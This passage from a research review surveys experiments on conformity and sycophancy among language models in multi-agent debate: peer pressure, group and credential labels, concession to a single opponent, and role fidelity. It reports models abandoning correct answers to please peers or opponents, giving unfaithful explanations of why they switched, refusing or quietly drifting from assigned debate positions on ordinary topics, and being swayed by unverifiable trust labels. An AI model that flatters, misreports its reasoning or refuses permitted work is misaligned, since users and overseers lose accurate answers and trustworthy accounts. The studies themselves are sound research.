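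*Debate or Vote* uses a mathematical model in which agents add each answer they see to their existing beliefs, so every ally would reduce conformity by the same amount. The small language models' results don't fit that pattern. They don't fit a strict majority count either, because conformity had already fallen by ten points with three allies, when wrong answers still led four to three. Counting the language model's own judgment as an eighth vote would make that a tie, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

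The small group also contained only two models, and one, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed far more than any other model in the study. The six medium models showed a similar pattern at lower rates, so the result is less likely to come from one unusual model. When the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, average conformity to a unanimous majority halved to 6.7%, and the small models responded more gradually to additional allies.

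Other experiments have found opposite effects from a single dissenter. Zhu and colleagues found that conformity fell when they added a peer who gave a different wrong answer, especially in Gemma and Llama models. In Weng and colleagues' study, one dissenter among six peers raised Qwen2-72B's loss of correct answers from about 30% to 39.9% in the condition where the peers had earlier been right. However, the dissenter had answered the earlier questions wrongly and the other five correctly, so the model had some reason to distrust the dissenter.

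### Who the peers are

The number of peers who give an answer can be useful evidence, but models also respond to arbitrary group names, which are not. Soffer and colleagues told each model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and labelled the seven peers who gave wrong answers as either all Blue or all Green. Conformity was 13.3% without labels, 16.4% when the peers were Blue, and 4.2% when they were Green. Labels for model families had a similar effect. Models conformed 16.4% of the time to peers labelled as their own family and 6.9% of the time to peers labelled as GPT models. When the labels distinguished AI systems from people, the models conformed more to AI peers (17.4%), but their conformity to human peers (11.8%) did not differ reliably from the rate without labels.

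People show the same tendencies more strongly than models do. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which conformity was 58% when the majority came from the participant's own group and 8% when it came from another group.

A correct ally could increase conformity to a wrong majority if the ally and the majority had different labels. Averaged over the three kinds of label, conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group was 16.7% without an ally, 16.4% with an ally from that group, and 21.4% with an ally from the other group. A model that weighed the answers as evidence might discount an outsider's answer, but it would have no reason to conform more because an outsider disagreed with the majority.

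Claims of trustworthiness had larger effects than group names. In another test, a sentence in the prompt described some peers as having passed safety training or an audit and others as not having passed. Conformity was highest, at 35.8%, when the wrong majority had this credential and the only correct peer lacked it. The models could not check the credential, so anyone who can write such a label can influence their answers. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the effects of group labels, but Soffer and colleagues did not try this in the credential test.

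They argue that RLHF is a poor explanation for these results, because training doesn't reward the model for a peer's approval. A general tendency to please also wouldn't explain why a model agrees less with Green peers than with unlabelled ones. They suggest that models learn the pattern from text in which people trust insiders more than outsiders, though the experiments don't test this.

### A model's own answer and a peer's

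Even without group names, debate prompts usually distinguish the model's own previous answer from the answers of "other agents". Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured the effect of this distinction in debates among five copies of a model, each of which saw one peer's response. When a copy and its peer disagreed, they counted how often the copy adopted the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy).

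More conformity than obstinacy doesn't by itself prove deference, because the model may already have considered the peer's answer more likely. To separate the two explanations, Choi and colleagues extend the account of belief weights from *Debate or Vote*:

conformity − obstinacy = [(α_peer − α_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / A

The weights α_peer and α_own are those the model already gives to its peer's answer and its own. The model adds w_peer and w_own because of who gave each answer, and A is the sum of all its weights after the exchange. The difference between α_peer and α_own reflects the model's beliefs, and the difference between w_peer and w_own is its identity bias.

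Suppose a model starts with a weight of 3 on its own answer and 2 on its peer's. If it adds 1 for its own response and 3 for the peer's, the weights become 4 and 5. It will then adopt the peer's answer with probability 5/9, even though it initially favoured its own. If it added 2 for each response, the weights would be 5 and 4, and it would keep its own answer with probability 5/9.

To remove identity bias, Choi and colleagues deleted the labels showing which response was the model's own and which was its peer's, and presented the two in random order. Because the peer is an identical copy of the model, conformity (adopting the peer's answer) and obstinacy (keeping its own) should then be about equal on average. The identity bias is the change in the gap between the two rates when the labels are removed. It favoured the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, and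 the model's own answer in the other two, both with Mistral-7B. On medical questions with labels, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%.

Some of this difference may come from the order of the responses. The standard prompt always placed the peer's response after the model's own, while the anonymous version varied the order. Randomizing the order while keeping the labels would show how much of the effect comes from the labels.

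Anonymity reduced harmful changes more than helpful ones. In the same Qwen test, the model gave up a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, and replaced a wrong answer with a correct one 14.9% less often. Yet the accuracy of the debates stayed largely the same across the question sets. Choi and colleagues argue that their theory predicts this, because removing names adds no new evidence about the answer. They also examined five cases in which anonymity led to a wrong answer. In four of them, the model weighed both responses equally and then accepted a faulty one.

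### What remains inside a model that gives way

A model that adopts the majority's answer may still be processing the facts that support its original one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for such facts in four open models, using questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to work out that the country is Spain before it can answer "Madrid". The model first answered alone, and then three scripted peers gave a wrong answer such as "Rome". Neither "Spain" nor "Italy" appeared in the prompt.

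As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every position. Ni and Zou took these lists at the point where the model was about to give its second answer and translated them into words with a method called the Jacobian lens. If h is the list at one layer, the lens gives every word fragment in the model's vocabulary a score:

scores = W · norm(J · h)

J is the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the model's final layer, measured on ordinary text. "Norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and W converts the result into scores for word fragments. Ni and Zou counted "Spain" as represented if it ranked among the top 100 of at least 128,000 fragments. They subtracted the rate for an unrelated country or city, so a score of 0 means the original premise appeared no more often than an unrelated one.

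They also repeated the test with the model's first answer hidden. The table shows how often models switched to their peers' answer, and the score for the original premise in those cases.

| Model | Switched, first answer visible | Premise score | Switched, first answer hidden | Premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
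| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Three of the four models clearly represented the original premise while giving the majority's answer when their first answer was visible. All four did so when it was hidden, so they could not simply have copied the premise from it. Ni and Zou chose the layers and the main hypotheses before collecting the test data, so they are unlikely to have picked out a chance result. But the signal is weak in most of the models. When Ni and Zou counted only the top 10 fragments, the score with the first answer visible fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others.

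Hiding the models' own first answers from them also changed how often they gave those answers up, and the difference was very large for Qwen3.5-4B. Debates usually show a model its earlier answer but most Asch-style tests do not, so conformity rates from those tests may not apply to debates.

A model might represent a premise internally without the premise influencing its answer. To test this, Ni and Zou altered the internal numbers of models that had given way, pushing them towards the original premise. Qwen3.5-4B's most likely next word then matched its original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they pushed towards an unrelated premise. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%. The push had no effect on Gemma or Llama. This test was exploratory, and Ni and Zou chose the strength of the push after seeing the results.

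A model can represent a premise without believing it. The second prompt still mentions the Sagrada Familia, so a model may work out "Spain" just by reading it, even if it then accepts "Rome". Models that switched also represented the premise behind the peers' answer more than models that had merely seen that answer mentioned. A low score for the original premise doesn't prove that a model was persuaded, either. When a coordinator told the models which answer to give regardless of what they believed, that score was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and close to zero in the other three.

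### Telling persuasion from compliance

Psychologists distinguish private acceptance of a group's view from public compliance with it. Researchers can tell the two apart in people by asking a participant again in private, after the group has left. This doesn't work with a language model, because a new prompt doesn't include the debate. The model will tend to repeat its first answer whether or not its peers had persuaded it.

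Asking within the same conversation is not much better. Weng and colleagues asked two models to explain 514 answers that had changed under peer influence. Llama3-70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260. This difference may reflect how the models describe their answers rather than what caused them, and the researchers had no independent record of the causes with which to check the explanations.

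Experimenters can test whether a model is responding to its peers' identity or to their reasons by changing details that have no bearing on the correct answer. If the model switches its answer when its peers are labeled Blue but not when they are labeled Green, the label affected its decision. The same is true if removing the label from a peer's response changes how often the model adopts it. If the model switches only when its peers give better reasons, persuasion is a better explanation.

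Measuring models' internal states can show that their agreement may be shallow, but it has not yet produced better decisions. Ni and Zou ran free-answer debates among three copies of each of four models and compared the most common stated answer with the answer that the copies' internal states favoured. After the first exchange, the stated answers were at least as accurate for all four models. For Qwen3.5-4B, they were 76% accurate, against 71% for the internally favoured answers. Soffer and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of collecting and combining every model's answer before any model sees the others'. The experimenter then knows how many models reached the answer independently, even if they all agree by the end.

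## How models concede to a single opponent

A single opponent has no majority behind it, so a model that gives up a correct answer is responding to the opponent's arguments, its persistence, or simply to being contradicted. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, tested this early on with ChatGPT. They kept only the questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly alone, and had it write a wrong solution to each. A second copy of ChatGPT then played a user who believed the wrong solution. Both copies were told to work out the correct answer together. After each had stated its solution, they argued for two more rounds. The first copy failed to defend its answer if the two ended up agreeing on a wrong one.

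ChatGPT correctly answered 48 to a question about how many brownies Greta has left at the end of her birthday. The opponent replied that Greta's 66 brownies were "equivalent to 660 individual brownies" and arrived at 480. ChatGPT called this calculation accurate and apologised for its supposed mistake.

Wang and colleagues ran two conversations per question, and each side opened one. The table shows the share of conversations in which the defence failed, for ChatGPT and for smaller samples with GPT-4.

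| Questions | Model | Model speaks first | Opponent speaks first | Failed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | ChatGPT | 36.0% | 12.3% | 41.6% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.0% | 32.0% |
| PrOntoQA (logic) | ChatGPT | 37.8% | 63.2% | 79.2% |
| PrOntoQA (logic) | GPT-4 | 16.5% | 4.0% | 19.0% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | ChatGPT | 19.5% | 4.2% | 22.8% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | GPT-4 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 8.7% |

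The last column gives each model two chances to fail, so the other two columns better estimate how often it fails in a single debate. Speaking first usually made a model more likely to concede, but it made ChatGPT less likely to concede on the logic questions.

ChatGPT's confidence made surprisingly little difference. Wang and colleagues had it solve each question nine more times and measured its confidence by the share of solutions it got right. Even on GSM8K, where confidence had its strongest effect, the defence failed at least once on 35.1% of the questions that ChatGPT had solved correctly all nine times. Recognising that the opponent was wrong didn't help much either. When asked before the debate, ChatGPT rejected 64.0% of the opponent's GSM8K solutions, but its defence still failed on 37.4% of those questions.

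Wang and colleagues read 30 of the failed GSM8K debates. In half of them, ChatGPT gave in immediately, usually with an apology. In another 30% it disputed minor points and missed the main error, and in 20% it misunderstood the opponent, so at least some of these failures reflect poor reasoning more than deference. Wang and colleagues suspect that human trainers reward models for admitting mistakes the models can't identify, which teaches them to apologise in response to superficial cues. They could not inspect the training data to check this.

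Their count also leaves out debates in which ChatGPT only softened its position. Many debates on common-sense questions ended with both sides agreeing that "it depends", and Wang and colleagues counted these as successful defences because they judged that most of the questions had no definite answer. Counting them as failures raises ChatGPT's failure rate on StrategyQA from 22.8% to 50.2%. In one debate on a similar set of questions, ChatGPT correctly answered that nurses don't need to find a vein before giving a flu shot, then accepted the opponent's suggestion that it depends on the patient.

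### A test for justified concession

The opponent in this experiment was always wrong, so a model that never changed its position would have scored perfectly. To tell concession from reasonable updating, an experimenter has to give the same model sound arguments in some debates and unsound ones in others, then check whether it yields more often to the sound ones.

The difference g − b measures how much a model responds to the quality of an argument, where g is the rate at which it yields to sound arguments and b is the rate at which it yields to unsound ones. The difference is zero for a model that yields to 90% of each kind, and also for one that yields to 5% of each. It is 0.6 for a model that yields to 80% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones.

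Sound arguments usually support correct answers, so a model might change its answer because it recognises the right one, whatever the argument for it. Experiments therefore also need debates in which the opponent argues badly for a correct answer. The arguments should be similar in length and confidence, and experiments should include a condition without an opponent to measure how often the model changes its answer anyway.

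Wang and colleagues measured only b. Hao and colleagues came closer by comparing a peer's false explanations with irrelevant text, but they included no sound arguments. The experiments in the rest of this section don't compare sound and unsound arguments either, so they can show how often models yield but not how often yielding was justified.

### Measuring sycophancy between debaters

Yao and colleagues apply their definition of sycophancy to judges as well as debaters. A sycophantic judge repeats a polished or confident answer without assessing it. They ran five-round free-answer debates with two open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. In some debates, a judge (another copy of Qwen) then had to choose one of the debaters' answers.

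Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. It covers only debates that begin with the debaters disagreeing and at least one of them correct, a state they call positive disagreement (PD):

collapse rate = |PD₀ ∩ (NA + ND + PD)| / |PD₀|

PD₀ is the set of debates that start with the debaters disagreeing and at least one of them correct. A debate can end with all the debaters agreeing on a wrong answer (NA), disagreeing with none correct (ND), or still disagreeing with at least one correct (PD). It avoids collapse only if every debater ends up correct.

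The rate therefore includes stalemates. If one debater is right, the other is wrong, and both hold their positions for five rounds, the debate counts as collapsed although neither has conceded. The rates in brackets below are not concession rates.

| Questions | Debaters | Better model alone | Debate, no judge (collapse rate) | Debate with judge (collapse rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen, Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% (62.7%) | 71.1% (45.8%) |
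| MMLU-Pro | Llama, Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% (62.1%) | 65.6% (36.8%) |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen, Llama | 66.5% | 65.8% (55.3%) | 72.3% (41.6%) |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen, Qwen | 85.5% | 83.6% (81.7%) | 86.7% (41.3%) |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama, Llama | 85.0% | 83.7% (86.4%) | 85.3% (41.2%) |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen, Llama | 85.5% | 81.0% (80.4%) | 86.5% (35.5%) |

Without a judge, two debaters were no more accurate than the better model alone in five of the six rows, and barely more accurate in the sixth. Adding a judge raised accuracy in every row. It also lowered the collapse rate, partly because the judge had to pick an answer, which ended every stalemate.

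Two further measures concern individual debaters. The negative agreement rate is how often a debater abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. For the sycophancy score, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rates how much each new answer echoes a peer, from 0 to 100. The two measures had a correlation of 0.902 across the teams on CommonsenseQA. Yao and colleagues conclude that debaters usually lose correct answers through superficial agreement.

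The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The rating prompt instructs GPT-5-mini to look for answers that changed to match a peer's, so a debater that switches often tends to score highly on both measures. The prompt also has no instruction to consider whether the peer argued well, so a debater that briefly and rightly accepts a good correction could get a high score.

The sycophancy score was lowest in the first round and rose as the debates went on. Yao and colleagues recommend stopping after two or three rounds.

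### Whether the most combative debaters did best

Yao and colleagues wrote eight system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to vary how agreeable the debaters were. They instructed the level 1 debater, the "troublemaker", to be accurate and honest even if that meant disagreeing, and the level 8 debater, the "peacemaker", to please the others and agree with them even if that meant being less accurate. They didn't instruct any debater to oppose its peers, so the troublemaker is more independent than combative.

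Yao and colleagues then tried every combination of levels, including no prompt, for pairs of debaters without a judge. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy for two copies of Qwen ranged from 82.0%, with two peacemakers, to 83.9%. For Qwen and Llama, it ranged from 79.0% to 82.1%, with two troublemakers. In a team of one Llama and two Qwens, however, the best combination included a peacemaker. They recommend mixing the two roles, arguing that some agreeableness lets a debate reach a conclusion.

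There is little evidence for any particular combination of prompts. The best combinations raised accuracy over no prompt by only 0.3 points for the two Qwens and 1.1 points for Qwen and Llama. Yao and colleagues chose them from 45 and 81 combinations respectively, using the same questions on which they report accuracy, so some combination would probably have come out ahead by chance. The evidence that excessive agreeableness does harm is stronger. The worst teams were typically highly sycophantic, and on MMLU-Pro the worst combination for Qwen and Llama scored 5.9 points below the best.

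Giving the judge the same range of personalities made little difference. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed at about 86–87% for mixed teams at every level. This may be because a judge can't please both debaters when they disagree.

### Speaking order in moral debates

Models differ greatly in how readily they give way, and speaking order can reverse the difference. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models chose among five verdicts, such as blaming the writer, blaming everyone, or blaming nobody. The researchers instructed them to change their verdict if necessary, but not merely to reach consensus. In the first design, both models answered at the same time, read each other's explanations, and continued for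 up to four rounds if they disagreed.

| Pair | Disagreed at first | First model revised | Second model revised | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 | 33.9% | 28.2% | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.0% | 34.1% | 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.4% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 17.4% |

All the percentages are shares of the 1,000 disputes. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates with Gemini, while Gemini changed its own in 412 of the 464 debates that began with a disagreement. Not all of these changes were concessions. Only 290 of the 464 debates ended in agreement, so in at least 122 of them Gemini changed its verdict but still disagreed with GPT-4.1 at the end.

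In the second design, the models answered in turn, so the second model read the first one's verdict before giving its own. When Claude answered first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it immediately in nearly 90% of disputes, compared with 66.1% when they answered separately. When GPT-4.1 answered first, Claude agreed immediately in about 40%. Gemini also agreed about 90% of the time when it answered second, whichever model it faced.

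To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that gives each possible verdict v a score:

score(v) = θ + φ + α·[v was the model's last verdict] + γ₁·n₁ + γ₂·n₂

A higher score makes the verdict more likely. θ is the model's general preference for the verdict, and φ is how well the verdict suits the dispute. The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. n₁ is the number of times the verdict appeared in earlier rounds, and n₂ is the number of times other models have already given it in the current round. The weight α measures inertia, and γ₁ and γ₂ measure conformity.

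For GPT-4.1, having given a verdict in the previous round multiplied the odds of giving it again by 8.31, and reading it from another model in the current round multiplied the odds by 9.20. For Gemini the figures were 2.76 and 5.21, and for Claude 4.39 and 1.03. GPT-4.1 was therefore the model most inclined both to repeat its own verdict and to follow one it had just read. It rarely gave up a verdict it had already given, but it readily adopted another model's when it had not yet given one. Either of the two designs alone would have shown only one of these tendencies.

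These disputes have no agreed correct verdict, so the rates don't show whether a model was right to change its mind. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also used another model to identify up to five values, such as honest communication or personal autonomy, in each explanation the models gave. When an initial disagreement ended in consensus, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when it didn't. The models' stated reasons converged along with their verdicts, which could mean that one model persuaded the other or that one copied the other's explanation.

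### How agreement with a wrong claim spreads

The opponent may also be a user whose claim several models assess together. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) had a user endorse a wrong answer to an MMLU question and asked six open Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, whether the user was correct. Each model first gave a one-word verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", on its own. It then saw the other models' verdicts and could change its own in later rounds.

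Accuracy fell over the rounds, so discussion made the group more likely to accept the user's mistake. Smaller models changed their verdicts more often than larger ones. Kasprova and colleagues also measured each model's influence by counting how often other models switched to the verdict it had held in the previous round. The smallest Llama accounted for 23% to 27% of each other model's switches, more than the 20% expected if all five peers had equal influence. But because there are only two possible verdicts, a model that switches agrees with every peer that held the other verdict, so the count can't show which of them, if any, caused the switch.

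They then tried to limit the spread by telling each model how sycophantic its peers were. They first asked each model a separate set of questions without a user's opinion, then measured how often it endorsed a user's wrong answer that differed from its own. The discussion prompt used these ratings to label peers from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". With the labels, the accuracy of the majority verdict rose by 10.5 percentage points. On fifteen new subjects, the same ratings raised it by 14 points.

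Because the user was always wrong, a group could also improve by rejecting more claims. The labels encouraged this, since the prompt explained that a sycophantic peer had tended to validate "the user's incorrect stance". Random labels with similar wording reduced sycophancy less, which suggests that the ratings themselves were useful. A test with users who are sometimes right would show whether the labels also make models reject correct claims. The labels also didn't consistently weaken the smallest Llama's apparent influence. Its share of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's switches fell from 24% to 15%, but its share of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's switches stayed at 27%.

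### Scoring how a debate proceeds

If a question has no known answer, researchers can still examine how the debaters changed their positions. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) developed four measures for this in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*. In every round, each agent states a position x from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and another language model rates the quality q of the agent's reasoning from 0 to 1.

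*Engagement* is the average of q·|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| over all agents and rounds after the first. A move from −2 to 1 counts as 2.7 if the agent justifies it well (q = 0.9) and 0.6 if it justifies it badly (q = 0.2). *Responsiveness* counts moves towards the other agents' average position in the previous round, also weighted by q.

*Influence asymmetry* measures whether one agent dominates. If pₐ is agent a's share of all the moves that agents make towards one another's earlier positions, and there are A agents, then

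asymmetry = 1 − (−Σ pₐ log pₐ) / log A.

The result is 0 when every agent has equal influence and 1 when a single agent has all of it. *Balance* is high when the agents' positions converge gradually. It falls close to zero if they converge entirely in one round, and it also falls if they repeatedly move together and apart.

These measures matched people's judgments better than agreement among the agents did. Pitre and colleagues showed annotators pairs of debates about politics and city planning and asked which had better deliberation. The four measures together predicted the annotators' choice 70% to 75% of the time, while whether the agents had reached consensus predicted it 51% to 57% of the time, little better than chance. On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, the measures were also associated with accuracy. When most agents began with a wrong answer, debates with high scores ended with the correct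 one 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores.

The measures nearly test whether a concession is justified, but q is a rating of the reasoning of the agent that changes position, not of the argument it is responding to, so an agent that carefully justifies accepting a bad argument will score well. Responsiveness is also hard to distinguish from conformity, since both involve moving towards the group. When Pitre and colleagues prompted agents to agree without evidence, engagement fell by 64% but responsiveness by only 31%. Accuracy also levelled off or declined when some of the measures rose beyond moderate values, perhaps because agents were changing correct answers too readily.

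### Growing confidence when sides are fixed

The experiments described so far let models change their position. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, instead assigned ten models to argue for or against policy proposals. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal that had to quote the opponent's claims, and a closing speech. After each speech, the debater privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The two sides' actual chances add up to 100, so well-calibrated debaters would average 50.

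| Opponent | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| A copy of the same model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| A copy, with the chance of winning given as exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

The debaters started out overconfident and grew more confident as they read their opponents' arguments. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up putting their own chance of winning above 75%. Prompting debaters to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise in confidence to about three points.

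This rise in confidence contradicts the idea that language models generally lose confidence when another model opposes them. It doesn't show that they come to believe the side they argue, because a debater can expect to win with a case it considers false. The figures also can't show that the opponent's arguments caused the rise, because in all the main conditions the debaters wrote more speeches of their own between ratings, which alone might have raised their confidence.

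Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash took part in these debates and in the moral disputes, where they often changed their verdicts. The designs differ in several ways besides the assignment of sides, including the topics and the instruction to rebut the opponent. A direct comparison would have the same models debate the same questions with and without assigned positions, and would record their confidence and concessions.

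## When a model will not argue the side it was given

Prasad and Nguyen's debaters grew more confident that they would win with their assigned sides. In other experiments, models fail to argue for the side they were given. Suppose an experimenter tells a model to argue that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without significant job losses. The model may *refuse* to write an argument. It may *hedge*, for instance by writing that the evidence is mixed and the effect depends on the region. It may *drift*, opening with the case for the higher wage and moving over several turns towards the view it would give if asked directly. Or it may *argue the opposite side*, claiming that the higher wage would destroy jobs.

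All four lower a model's *role fidelity*, the share of its outputs that argue for the assigned side, but they affect a judge differently. A refusal is obvious, so the experimenter can discard the debate or find another debater. Hedging is harder to notice, because a judge may take a half-hearted case to be the best one for that side. Arguing the opposite side has the same effect on the judge as conceding.

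### Refusals by small open models

In *InspireDebate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to train small open models to debate. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, frequently declined to argue about sensitive topics. When they asked Llama for an argument in favour of "We should abandon marriage", it replied that it could not provide one and offered to help with something else. They blame safety training, including RLHF, for teaching models to avoid controversial content.

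Size alone doesn't explain the refusals. The problem largely disappeared in a Llama and a Qwen of the same sizes that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. *InspireDebate* attributes this to greater capability and a greater tolerance for potentially unsafe responses, but its comparison can't separate the two. It reports no refusal rate and prints only one example. On its debate score, which runs from 0 to 1, the ordinary Llama averaged 0.393 and the DeepSeek version 0.623, but the gap could come from refusals, poor arguments or both.

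### Partisan roles that drift towards the model's own view

Drift takes several turns to appear. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of this, using GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all long since superseded. Each model wrote background stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including their positions on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and then played these characters in debates. A third character, whose only instruction was "You are an American", represented the model's own view.

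Before each debate and after every round of replies, each character rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The researchers kept these ratings out of the conversation so they could not influence later replies. They ran each debate 40 times with different characters and averaged the ratings.

The unaffiliated American held a steady position, and the partisans moved towards it, mostly in the first round. When that position was close to one party's, the other party's character moved the most. When it was between the two parties' positions, both partisans moved towards the middle.

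Two further results count against explaining this as ordinary concession to an opponent. The partisans moved in the same direction when the researchers removed the unaffiliated character. Two Republicans debating each other also became more moderate, although neither had an opponent to concede to. By contrast, people who talk with others who share their political views tend to become more extreme.

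Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model's own view. They collected 20 answers from a partisan character to each of 100 political questions and trained Mistral 7B on those 2,000 answers. In later debates, the characters kept their old background stories but moved towards the trained view. This is the study's best evidence that a model's own leaning affects how it plays a role, because the researchers changed only the leaning.

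The evidence about advocacy is less direct. The ratings don't show whether the speeches grew weaker, since a character that lowers its rating from 9 to 7 may still write a forceful speech. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) proposes having an outside model judge the characters' attitudes instead. Each character was also given an identity but never told to defend a position to the end, so one that moderated its view, as a real Republican might in conversation, was not necessarily failing at its task.

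### Arguments for the opposite side

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models express their assigned stance when they write an argument. They gave nine models a proposition and one of five stances, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and asked for an argument of at most 100 words. Each model then read its own argument in a new conversation, without seeing the assigned stance, and chose which of the five stances the argument expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each stance on 112 propositions.

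The two stances matched between 44% and 69% of the time, depending on the model. Most mismatches do little harm to a debate. For seven of the nine models, the most common error was that a moderate argument became a strong one for the same side. Complete reversals made up 0.5% of GPT-4.1's results and 1.8% of GPT-5.4's, but about 18% each for GPT-3.5 and a small Gemma model.

Some of these reversals may be mistakes by the model reading the argument. To check, Liu and colleagues had nine people label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". When the assigned stance was "Agree", most of the readers judged that all 20 texts argued against abandoning AI. One opened by stating that AI should not be abandoned, then recommended careful regulation. When the assigned stance was "Agree strongly", the readers found that stance in all 20 texts.

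GPT-5.4 could therefore argue for abandoning AI, and did so when the instruction was strong enough. It may have interpreted mild agreement as permission to add reservations, which then dominated the argument, but the researchers tested only one proposition this way. Strong wording also doesn't work for every model. Llama-4-Maverick argued the opposite of its assigned side in 2% of its arguments when the stance was "Disagree", but in 34% when it was "Disagree strongly".

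A model can also argue for the wrong side because it is confused about which side it was given, even if it has no preference for the other. Liu and colleagues noticed that models sometimes mishandled negation, as when arguing against a proposition that already contains a "not", and that they often argued the wrong side when the proposition contained a word such as "ban".

Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work made this worse. In one variation, the researchers told it to compare its draft with the assigned stance and revise the draft if they didn't match, and they gave the reading model a similar instruction. Reversals of "Agree" rose from 7.6% to 19.2%, and to 25.2% when the instruction was to check as an impartial third party would. They fell to 1.0% when GPT-5.4 also reasoned at greater length before answering. The reading model received these changes too, so it may account for some of the rise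 and fall.

### Measuring role fidelity

Dietrich measured role fidelity in TRUST, a system that grades political statements. Three models assess each statement. The critical advocate looks for evidence against it, and the charitable advocate looks for supporting evidence and good intentions. The balanced advocate takes no position and considers whether the statement can be verified. A program combines their scores into a grade from A to E, which is supposed to reflect real differences in perspective.

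The main test of the charitable role used 30 English statements. Some were empirical policy claims, such as the one about a $20 minimum wage, some concerned disputed research, and some were ideologically charged. Each statement went through three steps.

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the facts five times. Mistral Large then merged the results into one report, keeping any finding that appeared in at least two of the five.
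2. The charitable advocate, either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Large, read the statement and the fact-check. It scored the statement's factual quality from −2 to 2 and explained its assessment. Dietrich ran this step five times per statement, which gave 150 texts from Claude and, because six runs were missing, 144 from Mistral.
3. A separate call to Mistral Large classified each text as critical, balanced or charitable. Dietrich instructed it to ignore vocabulary and judge whether the text tried to legitimise the statement, to delegitimise it, or neither.

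Claude kept the charitable role in 39% of runs and Mistral in 67%. Dietrich also measured how far the texts strayed, by giving the critical role a value of −1, the balanced role 0 and the charitable role 1. If r is the assigned role's value and r̂ is the value of the role the classifier identified, then over N texts

expected drift distance = (1/N) Σ |r̂ − r|

directional drift = (1/N) Σ (r̂ − r).

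The classifier labelled 58 of Claude's texts charitable, 35 balanced and 57 critical. Claude's drift distance is (35 × 1 + 57 × 2)/150, or 0.99. Mistral's counts were 96, 33 and 15, which give a distance of 0.44. Directional drift is useful for a balanced advocate, which can drift towards either side, but it adds nothing here because a charitable advocate can drift only one way.

These counts also distinguish hedging from arguing the opposite side. When Claude left the charitable role, it wrote a critical text 62% of the time. Mistral did so in 31% of the cases where it left the role and wrote a balanced text in the rest. Dietrich considers arguing the opposite side the worse failure for TRUST, because the system then has a second critic instead of a defender.

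A last measure is the entropy of the labels, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of texts with each label. It is 0 if every text has the same label and about 1.10 if the three labels are equally common. The entropy of Claude's texts is 1.08 across all statements but averages 0.22 for a single statement. So Claude usually treated a given statement the same way in all five runs, and its role fidelity depended mainly on the statement.

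The models' own scores for factual quality predict when they kept the role.

| The advocate's own score | Claude: runs | Claude: kept role | Mistral: runs | Mistral: kept role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (largely plausible) | 40 | 100% | 57 | 95% |
| 0 (opinion or unverifiable) | 35 | 51% | 55 | 58% |
| −1 (selectively distorted) | 75 | 0% | 32 | 31% |

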